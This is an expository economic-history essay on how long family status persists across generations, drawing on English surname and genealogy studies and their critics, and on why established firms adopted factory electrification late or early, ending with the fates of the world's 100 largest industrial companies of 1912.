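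Suppose a country solicitor dies very rich because his railway shares soared. In the model, his children can expect much of his standing but none of his luck, so their wealth falls back a long way. Cases like this weaken the link between individual fathers and children. The elasticity that researchers measure is θ × *b*, where

θ = variance of *x* ÷ (variance of *x* + variance of *e*)

If *b* is 0.72 and latent status accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in wealth (θ = 0.6), the measured elasticity is 0.43.

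In a surname group of several hundred people, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the group's average wealth reflects its average latent status. Comparing averages across generations then gives *b* itself. This works only if researchers choose the groups without regard to the wealth they are measuring. A group of the richest fathers would include too many who were lucky, and their children's wealth would fall back toward the average as sharply as in the individual comparison.

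Clark and Cummins tested the model on more distant ancestors. In the model, luck weakens the measured link only once, however many generations separate two people, so the elasticity across *n* generations should be θ × *b*ⁿ. This formula gives 0.31 between grandfathers and grandchildren and 0.22 between great-grandfathers and great-grandchildren. The measured values were 0.29 and 0.26, whereas repeatedly multiplying the one-generation elasticity of 0.43 would give 0.18 and 0.08. The great-grandfather figure comes from only 360 cases, but the model clearly fits better than repeated multiplication.

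Its least convincing assumption is that nobody inherits *e*, since the solicitor can leave his children the money he made by luck on the railway shares.

### What a surname average captures

In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), Clark proposed a universal law of social mobility, with *b* nearly always between 0.7 and 0.8 whatever the society or period. Torche and Corvalan (2016), in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data*, object that a surname average describes a group, and that Clark treats it as a better measurement of individuals. They set out how the two are related:

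overall persistence = (share of variation within groups × persistence within groups) + (share of variation between groups × persistence between groups)

In Solon's hypothetical example of social groups, the parent-child figure of 0.5 is a weighted average of 0.3 within groups (weight 0.6) and 0.8 between groups (weight 0.4). A researcher who used group averages would find 0.8, but 0.5 is correct for individuals because the example contains no measurement error.

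Members of a group may share a region, a religion or useful contacts, or suffer the same discrimination, and any of these can keep the group's average status high or low for generations. Clark's American "elite" groups included Jewish and Japanese Americans, and his "underclass" groups included Native Americans and the descendants of enslaved Africans. Torche and Corvalan argue that this choice of groups helped raise his estimates of persistence. The objection applies less to England, where most of the rare surnames were not ethnic labels, although some of the rich names, including Bazalgette, came with Huguenot refugees from France.

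Solon points out that if Clark were right, other ways of grouping people should also give estimates of 0.7 to 0.8, but they often do not. American studies that grouped immigrants by country of origin, or men by the state where they were born, produced estimates of about 0.45. Raj Chetty and colleagues used American tax records to compare average incomes by surname and found 0.42 for all surnames and about 0.35 for rare ones. If single measures are poor signs of latent status, combining several should raise the estimate a good deal. But when Kelly Vosters added parents' education and occupation to their income, the American estimate rose only from 0.44 to 0.47.

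These results are strong evidence against a universal law, but surname estimates can be low for a technical reason. *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Santavirta and Stuhler, 2024) shows that the estimates depend on overlap, the probability that the data on the older generation include a given child's own parent. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler, 2026) demonstrates the effect of overlap with American men aged 30 to 40 in the 1940 census and men of their fathers' generation in the 1920 census. It scores each occupation by its typical income and estimates persistence in four ways.

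| Measure of the father's status | Estimated persistence |
|---|---|
| His own occupation | 0.39 |
| Surname average in a 5% sample that includes him | 0.44 |
| Surname average in the whole 1920 census | 0.59 |
| Surname average in a separate 5% sample | 0.29 |

In a small sample that includes the father, he may be the only person with his surname, so the "average" is just his own occupation and the estimate stays near 0.39. In a separate sample, the average usually comes from distant relatives or strangers, and the estimate drops. Chetty and colleagues had complete overlap, but rare surnames have few holders, so their figure of 0.35 was bound to be close to the ordinary parent-child estimate. Clark and Cummins avoided most of this problem by collecting every death and pooling hundreds of people. Poor overlap lowers estimates, so it cannot explain why theirs are high.

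Del Pizzo and colleagues offer a different explanation. Families pass on many characteristics that affect income, and each persists at its own rate. If a personality trait persists at 0.2 per generation, the resemblance between a person and an ancestor falls below 0.01 after three generations. If place of residence persists at 0.8, that takes about twenty generations. People with the same surname are often distant relatives, so they mostly share the characteristics that fade slowly. In the American census data, location and race were among the most persistent characteristics.

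On this account, 0.43 and 0.74 can both be correct. An advantage shrinks quickly in the first generation, as its short-lived parts disappear, and more slowly after that. The rich English surnames show this pattern, with elasticities of 0.63, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.80 in successive generations. The last figure has a wide margin of error. The first is probably too low, because Clark and Cummins classed names as rich by their wealth in that same generation, and so included some that had been lucky.

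### Cousins in English family trees

Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, used family trees instead of surname averages, covering 422,374 people in England between 1600 and 2022. Most of the trees came from members of the Guild of One-Name Studies, amateur genealogists who try to record everyone with a chosen rare surname, not only the successful ones. He measured status by occupation, higher education, literacy, house value, company directorships and neighbourhood deprivation, and calculated how closely relatives of each degree resembled one another.

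| Relatives | Correlation in occupational status, born 1780–1859 | Correlation in house value, born 1910–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Brothers and sisters (men only for occupation) | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| First cousins | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Second cousins | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Third cousins | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Fourth cousins | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Clark fitted these correlations with the formula

correlation = *h* × *b*ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps between two relatives in the family tree and *h* depends on the measure of status. Siblings are one step apart, first cousins three, and fourth cousins nine. The values of *h* varied widely, but *b* came out close to 0.79 for all the measures, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as well as recently. Clark concludes that mass schooling and the welfare state did not increase the underlying rate of social mobility at all.

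He treated wealth separately because parents can hand it over directly. He found that it faded even more slowly, with a *b* of 0.84 for people born between 1780 and 1859 and 0.86 for those born between 1860 and 1919. Both figures probably overstate how long a fortune benefits all of its founder's descendants, because the trees mainly follow the male line and a paternal grandfather's wealth predicted a grandchild's wealth three times as strongly as a maternal grandfather's.

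Dutch records also show strong resemblance between distant relatives. *Beyond the Parental Generation* compares the occupations of men who married in the Netherlands between 1854 and 1922. The correlation was 0.50 for brothers and 0.32 for cousins. If only parents had mattered, the cousins' figure would have been about 0.24.

The evidence that the English rate never changed is weaker. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Clark's data in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* and found that he had counted the same people many times. One of his fourth-cousin correlations used 17,382 pairs drawn from only 1,878 people. When they took one pair from each surname, the correlations between distant cousins were much higher. By Clark's own reasoning, if distant cousins are more alike than the formula predicts, status may have persisted more strongly in earlier generations,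 and mobility would have increased since. The pattern also fits the argument of Del Pizzo and colleagues that distant relatives still share only the most durable advantages.

### Has mobility changed since the nineteenth century?

Benning and colleagues also found that parent-child correlations in Clark's data generally fell over time. In his marriage records, the correlation between a groom's occupational status and his father's likewise fell, from 0.63 for marriages between 1837 and 1859 to 0.50 for 1900 to 1940 and 0.34 for 1980 to 2021. Clark switched to a different index of occupations in 1940, so part of the later fall may be artificial, but the earlier fall was measured with a single index.

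Most researchers would call this a rise in mobility. Clark can still call the underlying rate constant because, in the latent-status model, the parent-child correlation is θ × *b*. If occupation becomes a poorer sign of latent status, θ and the correlation fall while *b* stays the same. Benning and colleagues reply that he gives no reason to treat *b* as the proper measure of social mobility. The correlation, which has fallen, measures how far a father's job determines his son's, but how quickly the remaining advantage fades over the following century depends on *b*.

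In the United States, by contrast, the parent-child correlation rose. Xi Song and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term decline in intergenerational mobility in the United States since the 1850s*, linked fathers and sons across censuses, surveys and administrative records and ranked their occupations. The correlation between the ranks increased from less than 0.17 to as much as 0.32, mostly among Americans born before 1900. Much of the increase came from the decline of farming, because farmers' sons had been unusually mobile and there were fewer and fewer of them. After allowing for this, Song and colleagues found that mobility had been fairly stable.

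Their finding shows that industrialisation can greatly change the chances of ordinary sons by removing an occupation in which much of the population had worked. It does not directly contradict a constant *b*, because they measured the resemblance between fathers and sons, while Clark measured how quickly resemblance fades across more distant relatives.

The direction of the American trend is uncertain. According to Del Pizzo and colleagues, Zachary Ward found in 2023 that past persistence was higher than earlier studies had reported, after he corrected for errors in the records and the underrepresentation of Black families. Elisa Jácome and colleagues, who included women and Black Americans, found that mobility rose between people born in the 1910s and those born in the 1940s, mainly because the racial gap narrowed. The English and American figures move in different directions, so there is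 no sign that new technology generally weakens the link between parents' and children's status.

### Genes, upbringing or money

Clark's formula for cousins is the same as one that the statistician Ronald Fisher derived in 1918 for traits such as height. In Fisher's version, *h* is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes, and

*b* = (1 + *m*) ÷ 2

where *m* is the correlation between husbands' and wives' genes for that trait. If people chose partners at random, *m* would be 0, *b* would be 0.5, and fourth cousins would hardly resemble each other at all. A *b* of 0.79 requires an *m* of 0.57, so people would have to marry partners very similar to themselves.

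Clark finds signs of such matching in marriage records. He divided the correlation between grooms and their fathers-in-law by the correlation between grooms and their own fathers, to cancel out the error from using occupation to measure status. This ratio, which estimates how closely couples matched in underlying status, stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 from 1837 to 2021. He also reports that fathers and mothers predicted a child's schooling and occupation about equally well, as they should if the cause is genetic. Sons whose fathers died early resembled their fathers almost as closely as other sons did.

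Clark accepts that such data cannot prove genetic transmission, but argues that the pattern matches it closely. Benning and colleagues answer that the formula fits anything that families pass on, including money, knowledge and contacts, so *h* could measure the combined effect of all of these and *m* how similar spouses are in them. They found that the kinds of relative who were more alike in their fathers' wealth were also more alike in occupation, with a correlation of 0.91. They consider Clark's additional tests uninformative because, for example, a father who dies young can still leave his son money and well-placed relatives.

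*Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024) also criticises Clark for leaving cultural transmission out of his model. In *Hereditarian Fallacies?* (2025), Clark replies with more evidence that, in his view, fits direct genetic inheritance but not cultural transmission.

Swedish evidence makes the genetic explanation less likely. Del Pizzo and colleagues describe work by Dolores Collado and colleagues, who compared 141 correlations between different kinds of relative. Collado's team also found that couples matched closely on hidden advantages, but the standard genetic model did not fit their data well. Correlations between relatives alone cannot separate the effect of genes from that of upbringing or inherited property, because parents who pass on genes usually also raise their children and leave them property.

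Clark and Cummins (2025), in *How long do wealth shocks persist?*, tested whether inherited money itself keeps families rich. They used family size as a source of differences in inheritance that were unrelated to a family's abilities. Married couples in England before 1880 did not control their fertility, they argue, so family size was largely a matter of chance. A rich man's child with many siblings inherited less than one with few. This difference in wealth disappeared after three generations, although family wealth in general persisted for more than five. They conclude that wealth lasted because families passed on the behaviour and abilities that help people build and keep it.

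This supports the assumption that descendants eventually lose *e*, the part of a fortune that came from luck. It also suggests that a fortune someone made by chance from a new technology would not raise the family's position for long. However, siblings had divided the fortunes in this study, so the finding may not apply to entailed estates like that of the Ramels in Sweden, which passed undivided to one heir, or to fortunes so large that even an eighth of one makes an heir rich.

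### Lasting status and lost fortunes

Families can stay above average for generations even though most of their fortunes disappear. Families with the rich surnames in Clark and Cummins's study started with 187 times the average wealth. Four generations later they still had nearly four times the average, but 39 per cent of adults with those names left too little to need probate. One generation earlier, the group's average had already fallen below the cutoff for the richest fifth of the population.

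Individual outcomes are even harder to predict. With *b* at 0.72 and θ at 0.6, the correlation between a person's wealth and a great-great-grandfather's is 0.16, so the ancestor's wealth accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in descendants' wealth. A researcher can detect an old advantage in the average wealth of several hundred descendants, even though it is almost useless for guessing which of them is rich.

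A constant *b* means that a family's advantage shrinks at a constant rate, not that it is permanent. If *b* is 0.72, a family's expected lead, measured in logarithms, halves about every two generations, or a little over 60 years. If *b* is 0.79, halving takes almost three generations, or nearly 90 years. Clark's results imply that high-status families were declining throughout the period and that industrialisation did not speed up their decline.

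The longest test comes from Florence, where Barone and Mocetti found an earnings elasticity of 0.04 between 1427 and 2011, a span of nearly twenty generations. With a constant *b* of 0.72, the elasticity over that span would be less than 0.002, and with a *b* of 0.79 it would be about 0.01. Persistence would have to average roughly 0.85 per generation to produce 0.04. Matching people to the wrong ancestors would normally weaken the measured link, so the true figure may be higher.

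Barone and Mocetti suggest that Florence had almost no social mobility before industrialisation, and Santavirta and Stuhler also read the results as evidence that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now. If so, old advantages have faded faster in the modern era. Either way, little of the early advantage remains after six centuries. If a Florentine family earned 16 times the average in 1427, an elasticity of 0.04 implies that people with its surname would now earn about 12 per cent more than average.

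## Electrification and why established firms adopt new technology late or early

A firm's advantage often rests on particular buildings, machines and ways of working, which a new technology can make obsolete much faster than a family loses its schooling or contacts. Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and about 78 per cent in 1929 (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). Companies with steam-powered factories had to decide when to rebuild, while newcomers could plan a factory around motors from the start.

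### From line shafts to a motor on each machine

In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

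At first, most owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that managers could shut down one department without stopping the others. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors set up this way. A few manufacturers went further and fitted a motor to every machine, which engineers called unit drive. The methods overlapped for decades. Group drive still had keen defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn line shafts until 1962.

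Cheaper power was a minor benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total cost. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load.

Manufacturers gained much more from rearranging the factory. With no shafts overhead, they could place machines in the order of the work, use the whole floor and run cranes below the ceiling. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so these figures may be too high.

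### Why the national gains came late

Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up nearly forty years after Edison's first power station opened. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent afterwards. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the improvement to a new kind of factory, designed around electric power, that saved both labour and fixed capital.

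In a 1990 article comparing the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator, the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation for the delay. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article, quotes his central point that it was unprofitable to replace "still serviceable" factories built for steam and water power.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an existing steam-powered mill spends $90 on wages, materials and fuel to make a roll of cloth. A new electric mill would spend only $75 on these, but paying for the building and machines would add $20 a roll, for a total of $95. The owner of the steam mill should keep it, because $90 is less than $95. A newcomer has to build a mill of some kind, and cloth from a new steam mill would cost $110 a roll, so the newcomer builds an electric one. The owner of the old mill will switch once wear and tear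 pushes its running costs above $95 a roll.

The owner in this example adopts late because the old mill still makes money. But competition from electric mills would lower the price of cloth from about $110 to $95, shrinking the old mill's margin over running costs from $20 to $5. The firm would survive, though its mill would lose most of its value.

Growing incumbents, however, needed new buildings anyway and could electrify those. Some long-established firms were also enthusiastic about electric drive. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, which dated from the 1830s, said he would have installed it even if it had used several times as much power.

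In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007), Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe added experience with the old technology as a reason for late adoption. In their model, a plant becomes more productive over many years as the people in it learn to use its technology, and it loses much of that learning if it switches. A manufacturer with long experience of steam could therefore do better by keeping it than by adopting an early version of electric power. The transition in the model is slow only if firms have already built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology.

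### Was reorganisation the real obstacle?

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) argue in *Powering Up Productivity* that most factories lacked cheap electricity, and they dispute the idea that factories needed decades to adapt. Power companies could not yet send current over long distances at reasonable cost, so a factory's access to cheap power depended heavily on its location.

The study used census tables for industries within large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. It measured how much power each industry used per dollar of output in 1890, before electricity was common, and compared counties that had a hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres with counties that did not. If cheap electricity raised productivity, productivity in power-intensive industries should have grown more, relative to other industries, in the counties near a plant.

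By 1900, being near an electric power plant had raised labour productivity 4 per cent more in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th. By 1920 the difference was about 11 per cent, and it stayed there until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, ignoring location, they found no benefit until 1930, as earlier researchers had. Electricity therefore seems to have raised productivity quickly where it was cheap, though the gains took longer to appear in the national average. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, factories also had more capital per worker and a smaller share of skilled craftsmen in their workforce.

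The evidence for these early gains is less secure than that for 1920, because the main measure uses a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants. The results are much noisier with a list of the 44 stations that existed in 1900, although gains still appear by 1920. The census tables also combine old factories with new ones, so some of the fast local gains may have come from newcomers who built electric factories from scratch. If so, David could still be right about the owners of old plants.

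Evidence on individual factories is rare. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses reports from North Carolina's labour department for 1905 to 1926, which give each factory's revenue, employment, capital and energy use. Productivity and output rose in factories that electrified relative to those that did not, and factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify. The study attributes delays in electrification partly to the slow development of electricity transmission and partly to financial markets.

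Tight credit can protect established firms. In a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), firms build expertise in technologies they have already developed, so young firms tend to choose emerging ones. Tighter credit then reduces investment in new technologies more than in mature ones. An established manufacturer with savings could in principle have electrified when a newcomer could not borrow to do so, even if the newcomer had more to gain.

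### Large firms and small firms

Fiszbein and colleagues also looked at whether electrification had different effects where firms were large. They divided the industries in each county into two groups by whether average output per firm in 1890 was above or below the median.

| Outcome of access to cheap electricity | Industries with large firms | Industries with small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Large, immediate rise | No significant change until 1940 |
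| Output | Modest growth | Strong growth |
| Employment | Little growth | Strong growth |
| Number of firms | Fell | Rose |

The proposed explanation is that large firms faced less competition, so when power became cheaper they could keep prices up and take the saving as profit, while small firms had to expand. Electrification would then have made concentrated local industries more concentrated and added firms to fragmented ones.

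"Productivity" here means value added per worker in dollars, which rises if a firm's costs fall and its prices do not. The census tables do not include the quantity of goods produced, so some of the gain in industries with large firms may come from higher profit margins. The tables also do not track individual companies, so a fall in the number of firms could mean that the leaders of 1890 bought their rivals or that newer companies drove some of those leaders out.

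### Newcomers on the stock market

Jovanovic and Rousseau assembled stock prices for individual companies back to 1885 to compare the electrical era, which they date from 1894 to about 1930, with the computer era that began in 1971. Newly listed firms' share of total market value rose sharply between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977.

Investment across the economy also rises and falls, so Jovanovic and Rousseau divided the newcomers' share of market value by the overall investment rate. For example, if new listings made up 6 per cent of the market in a year when investment equalled 4 per cent of the country's capital, the ratio would be 1.5. The ratio was generally above 1 during electrification and reached 6.7 in 1896. In the computer era it was below 1 for most of the period up to 2003, although it rose rapidly towards the end.

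Jovanovic and Rousseau interpret the high early ratio as a sign that electricity favoured newcomers, who had no old equipment to adapt. However, the stock market was small in the 1890s, so even a modest group of new companies could make up a large part of it. They say this is the main reason the ratio declined over the long run, which makes it a poor guide to which technology favoured newcomers more.

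Some of the newcomers grew very large. General Electric joined the American stock market in 1892 and made up more than 2 per cent of the market's value by 1910. The telephone company AT&T joined in 1901 and made up 4.6 per cent by 1928, and General Motors joined in 1917 and made up more than 4 per cent by 1931. General Motors kept a share of 4 to 6.5 per cent until 1965 but had only 0.2 per cent in 2003, when General Electric still had 2.1 per cent.

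Mergers were also more common during electrification and the computer era than in the decades between. *Mergers as Reallocation* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2008) argues that mergers spread new technology much as the entry and exit of firms does. A 2004 draft explains that capital should move from firms that investors value poorly, relative to the cost of their assets, to firms that investors value highly. The model also predicts that a wave of closures should come before a wave of mergers, a pattern that was clearer during electrification than in the computer era.

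Mergers around 1900 were often a way to collude, though. Fiszbein and colleagues cite historians who argue that companies of the time grew big more through collusion than through technological advantage. The number of mergers therefore exaggerates how much reallocation electricity caused.

Other tests also give only weak support to the idea that new technology caused the turnover. If electricity brought in the newcomers, industries that used more of it should have had more new listings. Jovanovic and Rousseau found a slight tendency towards this across 15 manufacturing industries, but it was not statistically significant, and electricity use explained only 3 per cent of the variation in new listings. In the equivalent test for computers, the figure was 1 per cent.

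The average age of the leading companies is another clue to whether dominance persists, because it rises by one year every year if the same companies stay on top. It rose at about that pace in the two decades after the Great Depression, so the leaders were keeping their places. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that it was flat or falling in the electrical and computer eras, which means that younger firms were replacing older ones. But they report that between 1885 and about 1915 the leaders' average age, counted from incorporation, rose by more than one year per year, so for much of the electrical era companies with older charters were replacing younger ones.

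The evidence from share prices is also inconclusive. As expected, older companies did worst in the industries that later relied most on computers when measured from 1971 to 1990 or 1995, but the pattern from 1971 to 1975 was the reverse. For electrification, Jovanovic and Rousseau had usable prices for only 56 companies and found no significant effect. Small companies outgrew large ones over the long run, but no faster during the two technological eras than at other times, which Jovanovic and Rousseau call puzzling.

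Computers spread more slowly than electricity had, and Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that one reason was the larger fall in their price. Relative to other goods, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10, while the price of computing power fell by a factor of 10,000. A company that put off buying computers for a few years could get the same power for far less.

### When a threat makes the incumbent move first

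Even an incumbent with no old factory to scrap can have a weaker reason to innovate than an outsider, because a new product partly replaces profits that the incumbent already earns and the outsider doesn't. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained this in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect.

Suppose an incumbent earns 10 a year, and a new technology would change profits as follows.

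| Who has the new technology | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 14 | 0 |
| The entrant | 3 | 6 |

If no rival threatens, the incumbent gains only 4 from the technology, because it would have earned 10 of the 14 anyway. The entrant would gain 6. If the technology costs 5 to develop, the entrant would develop it and the incumbent would not, although the incumbent could earn far more with it than the entrant could.

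Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by assuming instead that a patent is for sale and the entrant will buy it if the incumbent does not. The incumbent would earn 14 with the patent and 3 without it, so it would pay up to 11, while the entrant would pay no more than 6. The incumbent wins the bidding because a single seller with the new technology earns 14, while two competing firms would earn only 9 in total. The incumbent's current earnings of 10 do not affect this comparison.

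Most real cases lie between the two. If the chance that an entrant will get the technology is *p*, an incumbent that does nothing can expect 10 − 7*p*, and the value of securing the technology is

14 − (10 − 7*p*) = 4 + 7*p*

This is 4 when there is no threat and 11 when entry is certain. It exceeds the entrant's 6 when *p* is above two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. An incumbent that underestimates the threat will therefore act as Arrow described, even if pre-empting the entrant would have been profitable.

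Pre-emption also requires that buying the technology keeps rivals out. If the entrant will arrive whatever the incumbent does, and adopting the technology as well would raise the incumbent's profit from 3 to 5, adoption is worth only 2. Pre-emption is also harder when there are several possible entrants. If two of them had different ways of making the product, and each demanded 6 to stay out, the incumbent would have to spend 12 to protect 11.

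This distinction separates the companies that made electrical equipment from those that used it. General Electric, which grew out of Edison's patented lamp, could hope to exclude competitors, but a cotton mill that bought electric motors could not stop other mills from buying them too. Most manufacturers therefore could not pre-empt their rivals, and their decision to electrify depended on the age of the plant, the price of power and the competition they expected.

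An incumbent may also buy a technology and leave it unused. Suppose a patented technology costs 5 to put into production. The incumbent would make 9 by using it, less than the 10 it makes now. But it would still pay up to 7 for the patent, because an entrant with the technology would cut its profit from 10 to 3. The entrant, which would also have to spend the 5, would pay only 1. The incumbent therefore outbids the entrant and keeps its position, and the new product never reaches the market.

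The advantage in bidding disappears if the technology is so good that its owner takes the whole market. Whichever firm owned it would earn 14 and the other nothing, so each would pay up to 14. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent may invest less than the entrant in such a case if nobody knows when the invention will succeed. Until it does, the incumbent keeps earning its 10 a year, so it has less reason to hurry.

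### Why old organisations manage some changes better than others

The arguments so far assume that an incumbent can use a new technology as well as anyone else once it decides to. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark questioned this in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). They distinguished new components from new ways of fitting components together. A company's departments and its engineers' habits tend to follow the layout of its existing product, so the company can handle a better component, but its staff may overlook a change in how the parts interact.

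Their evidence came from makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments was a leading supplier of one type. When Canon introduced a competing machine, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own, but Canon had redesigned how the parts worked together. Kasper's sales declined, and it left the industry in 1981. Clayton Christensen later told a related story about disk drives.

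Electrification changed both the components of factories and their layout. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor changed one component and left the rest of the factory as it was. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, changed where machines stood, how materials moved and which workers the factory needed. By Henderson and Clark's argument, established manufacturers should have adopted the motor easily but struggled with the new layout.

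*Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?* (Crouzet, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on recent data. The researchers began with 10,876 twentieth-century inventions with Wikipedia articles, and used a language model to judge whether the company most successful in first bringing each to market was less than ten years old. Older firms commercialised a large share of the inventions, roughly in line with their 80 per cent share of American employment. DuPont was more than a century old when it introduced nylon, and General Electric was well established when it began making jet engines. But new companies led in cars, aircraft and semiconductors.

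Crouzet and colleagues suggest that nylon suited DuPont because it resembled the rayon the company already made, whereas building cars required a different way of organising work. In their model, a firm accumulates rules as it solves problems in its original business. When it starts a new one, managers must justify any solution that conflicts with those rules. The share of their time left for production is

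1 − γ × Δ

where Δ is the probability that the old and new businesses disagree about a problem, and γ is the time it takes to settle a disagreement. Older firms have more rules and therefore a higher γ. With Δ at 0.3, for example, a young firm with a γ of 0.1 would lose 3 per cent of its managers' time, and an old firm with a γ of 0.5 would lose 15 per cent. If Δ is zero, age does not matter. Employee reviews support the assumption about rules, since staff at older companies more often mention them and complain about pointless meetings.

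Crouzet and colleagues measured how far a technology changes the style of work using a US government database that scores each occupation on 16 characteristics, such as attention to detail, independence and innovation. They compared the text of new patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks to predict which jobs would grow or shrink in an industry over the next five years. They then calculated how much these shifts would change the industry's average scores. For example, a carmaker that needs more software engineers and fewer hardware engineers would move towards flexibility and away from error prevention.

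Between 2003 and 2019, young firms did better where the predicted change was larger. Venture capital investment was about 40 per cent higher in industries where the predicted change was one standard deviation above the average. Among listed companies, a change of that size was associated with five-year sales growth about 2 percentage points higher for a five-year-old firm and 2.6 points lower for a fifty-year-old one. Results for employment growth were similar. Differences in firm size or access to finance did not explain the pattern.

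The number of patents in an industry generally made no difference to how young firms fared against old ones, so Crouzet and colleagues conclude that new technology does not in itself put old firms at a disadvantage. However, industries with more breakthrough patents attracted significantly more venture capital, which fits this conclusion less well.

The comparisons account for conditions in each year but not for lasting differences between industries. Computing, for example, may have both rapidly changing jobs and fast-growing young firms for reasons unrelated to rules and meetings. The effects are also modest. A fifty-year-old market leader whose sales grow 2.6 percentage points less over five years is unlikely to lose its position for that reason alone.

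Crouzet and colleagues also doubt that old firms fall behind because they fear replacing their existing profits (the replacement effect), since many old firms commercialise new inventions. But patent counts do not show how much of an old firm's current profit a new product would destroy. Nylon gave DuPont new markets, so it is a weaker test of the replacement effect than a product that would have made DuPont's main business worthless.

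## The largest firms from 1912 to 2018

DuPont and General Electric, which both prospered from new inventions long after they were established, were exceptions among the industrial giants of their time. *La evolución de las grandes empresas en el siglo XX* (Hannah, 1996) compares the 1912 and 1995 values of the world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912, adjusting for the general rise in share prices. By 1995, General Electric was worth nearly five times its 1912 value, and DuPont and its offshoots were worth about seven times theirs. The median company was worth 0.4 times its 1912 value.

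### The hundred giants of 1912

Hannah extended an earlier list to include almost every mining and manufacturing company in the world with a stock-market value of at least $26 million. For the few large family firms with no share price, he used net assets. The largest company was US Steel, with 221,025 workers. Kay recalls in *Never has the cult of gigantism gone so far* that US Steel's promoters expected the company to cut costs by rationalising production and to dominate a major international industry.

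These companies were already well established. They had been joint-stock companies for 32 years on average, and they had survived the years around the turn of the century when many overvalued mergers collapsed. Hannah thinks a list from 1900 would have shown faster decline.

To measure growth, Hannah adjusted each company's 1995 value for the rise in the American stock market since 1912, then divided it by the company's 1912 value. A ratio of 1 means a company kept pace with American shares. This standard is demanding because share prices rose by about 6 per cent a year, while the dollar lost about 4 per cent of its value a year. A company with a ratio of only 0.2 in 1995 was worth roughly as much as in 1912 after adjusting for inflation. If another company bought one of the hundred, Hannah used the purchase price, adjusted in the same way.

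*Die Überlebenschancen der Großen* (Hannah, 1998), a German version of the study, summarises the results. The categories overlap.

| Outcome by 1995 | Companies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Still among the world's 100 largest industrial companies | 21 |
| Independent and larger than in 1912 | 28 |
| Independent, whatever their size | 52 |
| Had gone through liquidation, nationalisation or bankruptcy | 29 |

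A quarter of the companies had disappeared within 33 years, and nearly half within 83. They still lasted far longer than ordinary businesses. Half of the English joint-stock companies of the late nineteenth century disappeared within about seven years.

Staying on the list was much easier for companies that started at the top. To be among the 100 largest in 1995, the smallest company of 1912 had to quadruple its size relative to the market. US Steel could lose nine-tenths of its relative size and keep a place, but it lost slightly more. If it had kept pace with the market, it would have been worth $90.5 billion in 1995, not far behind that year's largest industrial company, Royal Dutch Shell, at $107.6 billion. Its actual value was $8.7 billion, even though it had merged with a large oil company.

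The economist George Stigler had suggested that such a decline could benefit shareholders, who may earn more if a dominant company charges high prices and gradually loses customers to new competitors than if it cuts prices to keep them out. Hannah doubts that many of the companies planned their decline. He did not calculate total returns to shareholders, but the company histories mostly describe managers struggling with low profits. From 1912 to 1925, US Steel's shareholders earned less on average than those of other steelmakers.

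The companies' industries explain part of the difference in their fortunes.

| Industry in 1912 | Companies | Average ratio of final to 1912 value |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 14 | 3.7 |
| Electrical equipment | 5 | 2.7 |
| Chemicals | 10 | 2.4 |
| Branded goods | 18 | 1.3 |
| Iron, steel and heavy industry | 18 | 0.6 |
| Non-ferrous metals and other mining | 14 | 0.4 |
| Engineering | 10 | 0.4 |
| Coal | 7 | 0.2 |
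| Textiles and leather | 4 | 0.1 |

The electrical companies were already incumbents by 1912, almost two decades into the electrical era. On average they did well, but their results varied widely. General Electric reached a ratio of 4.7 and Siemens 3.4, while their rivals Westinghouse and AEG fell to 0.7 and 0.3. Hannah found more variation within industries than between them. An early lead in a technology that went on to transform the economy therefore did not guarantee that a company would hold its position.

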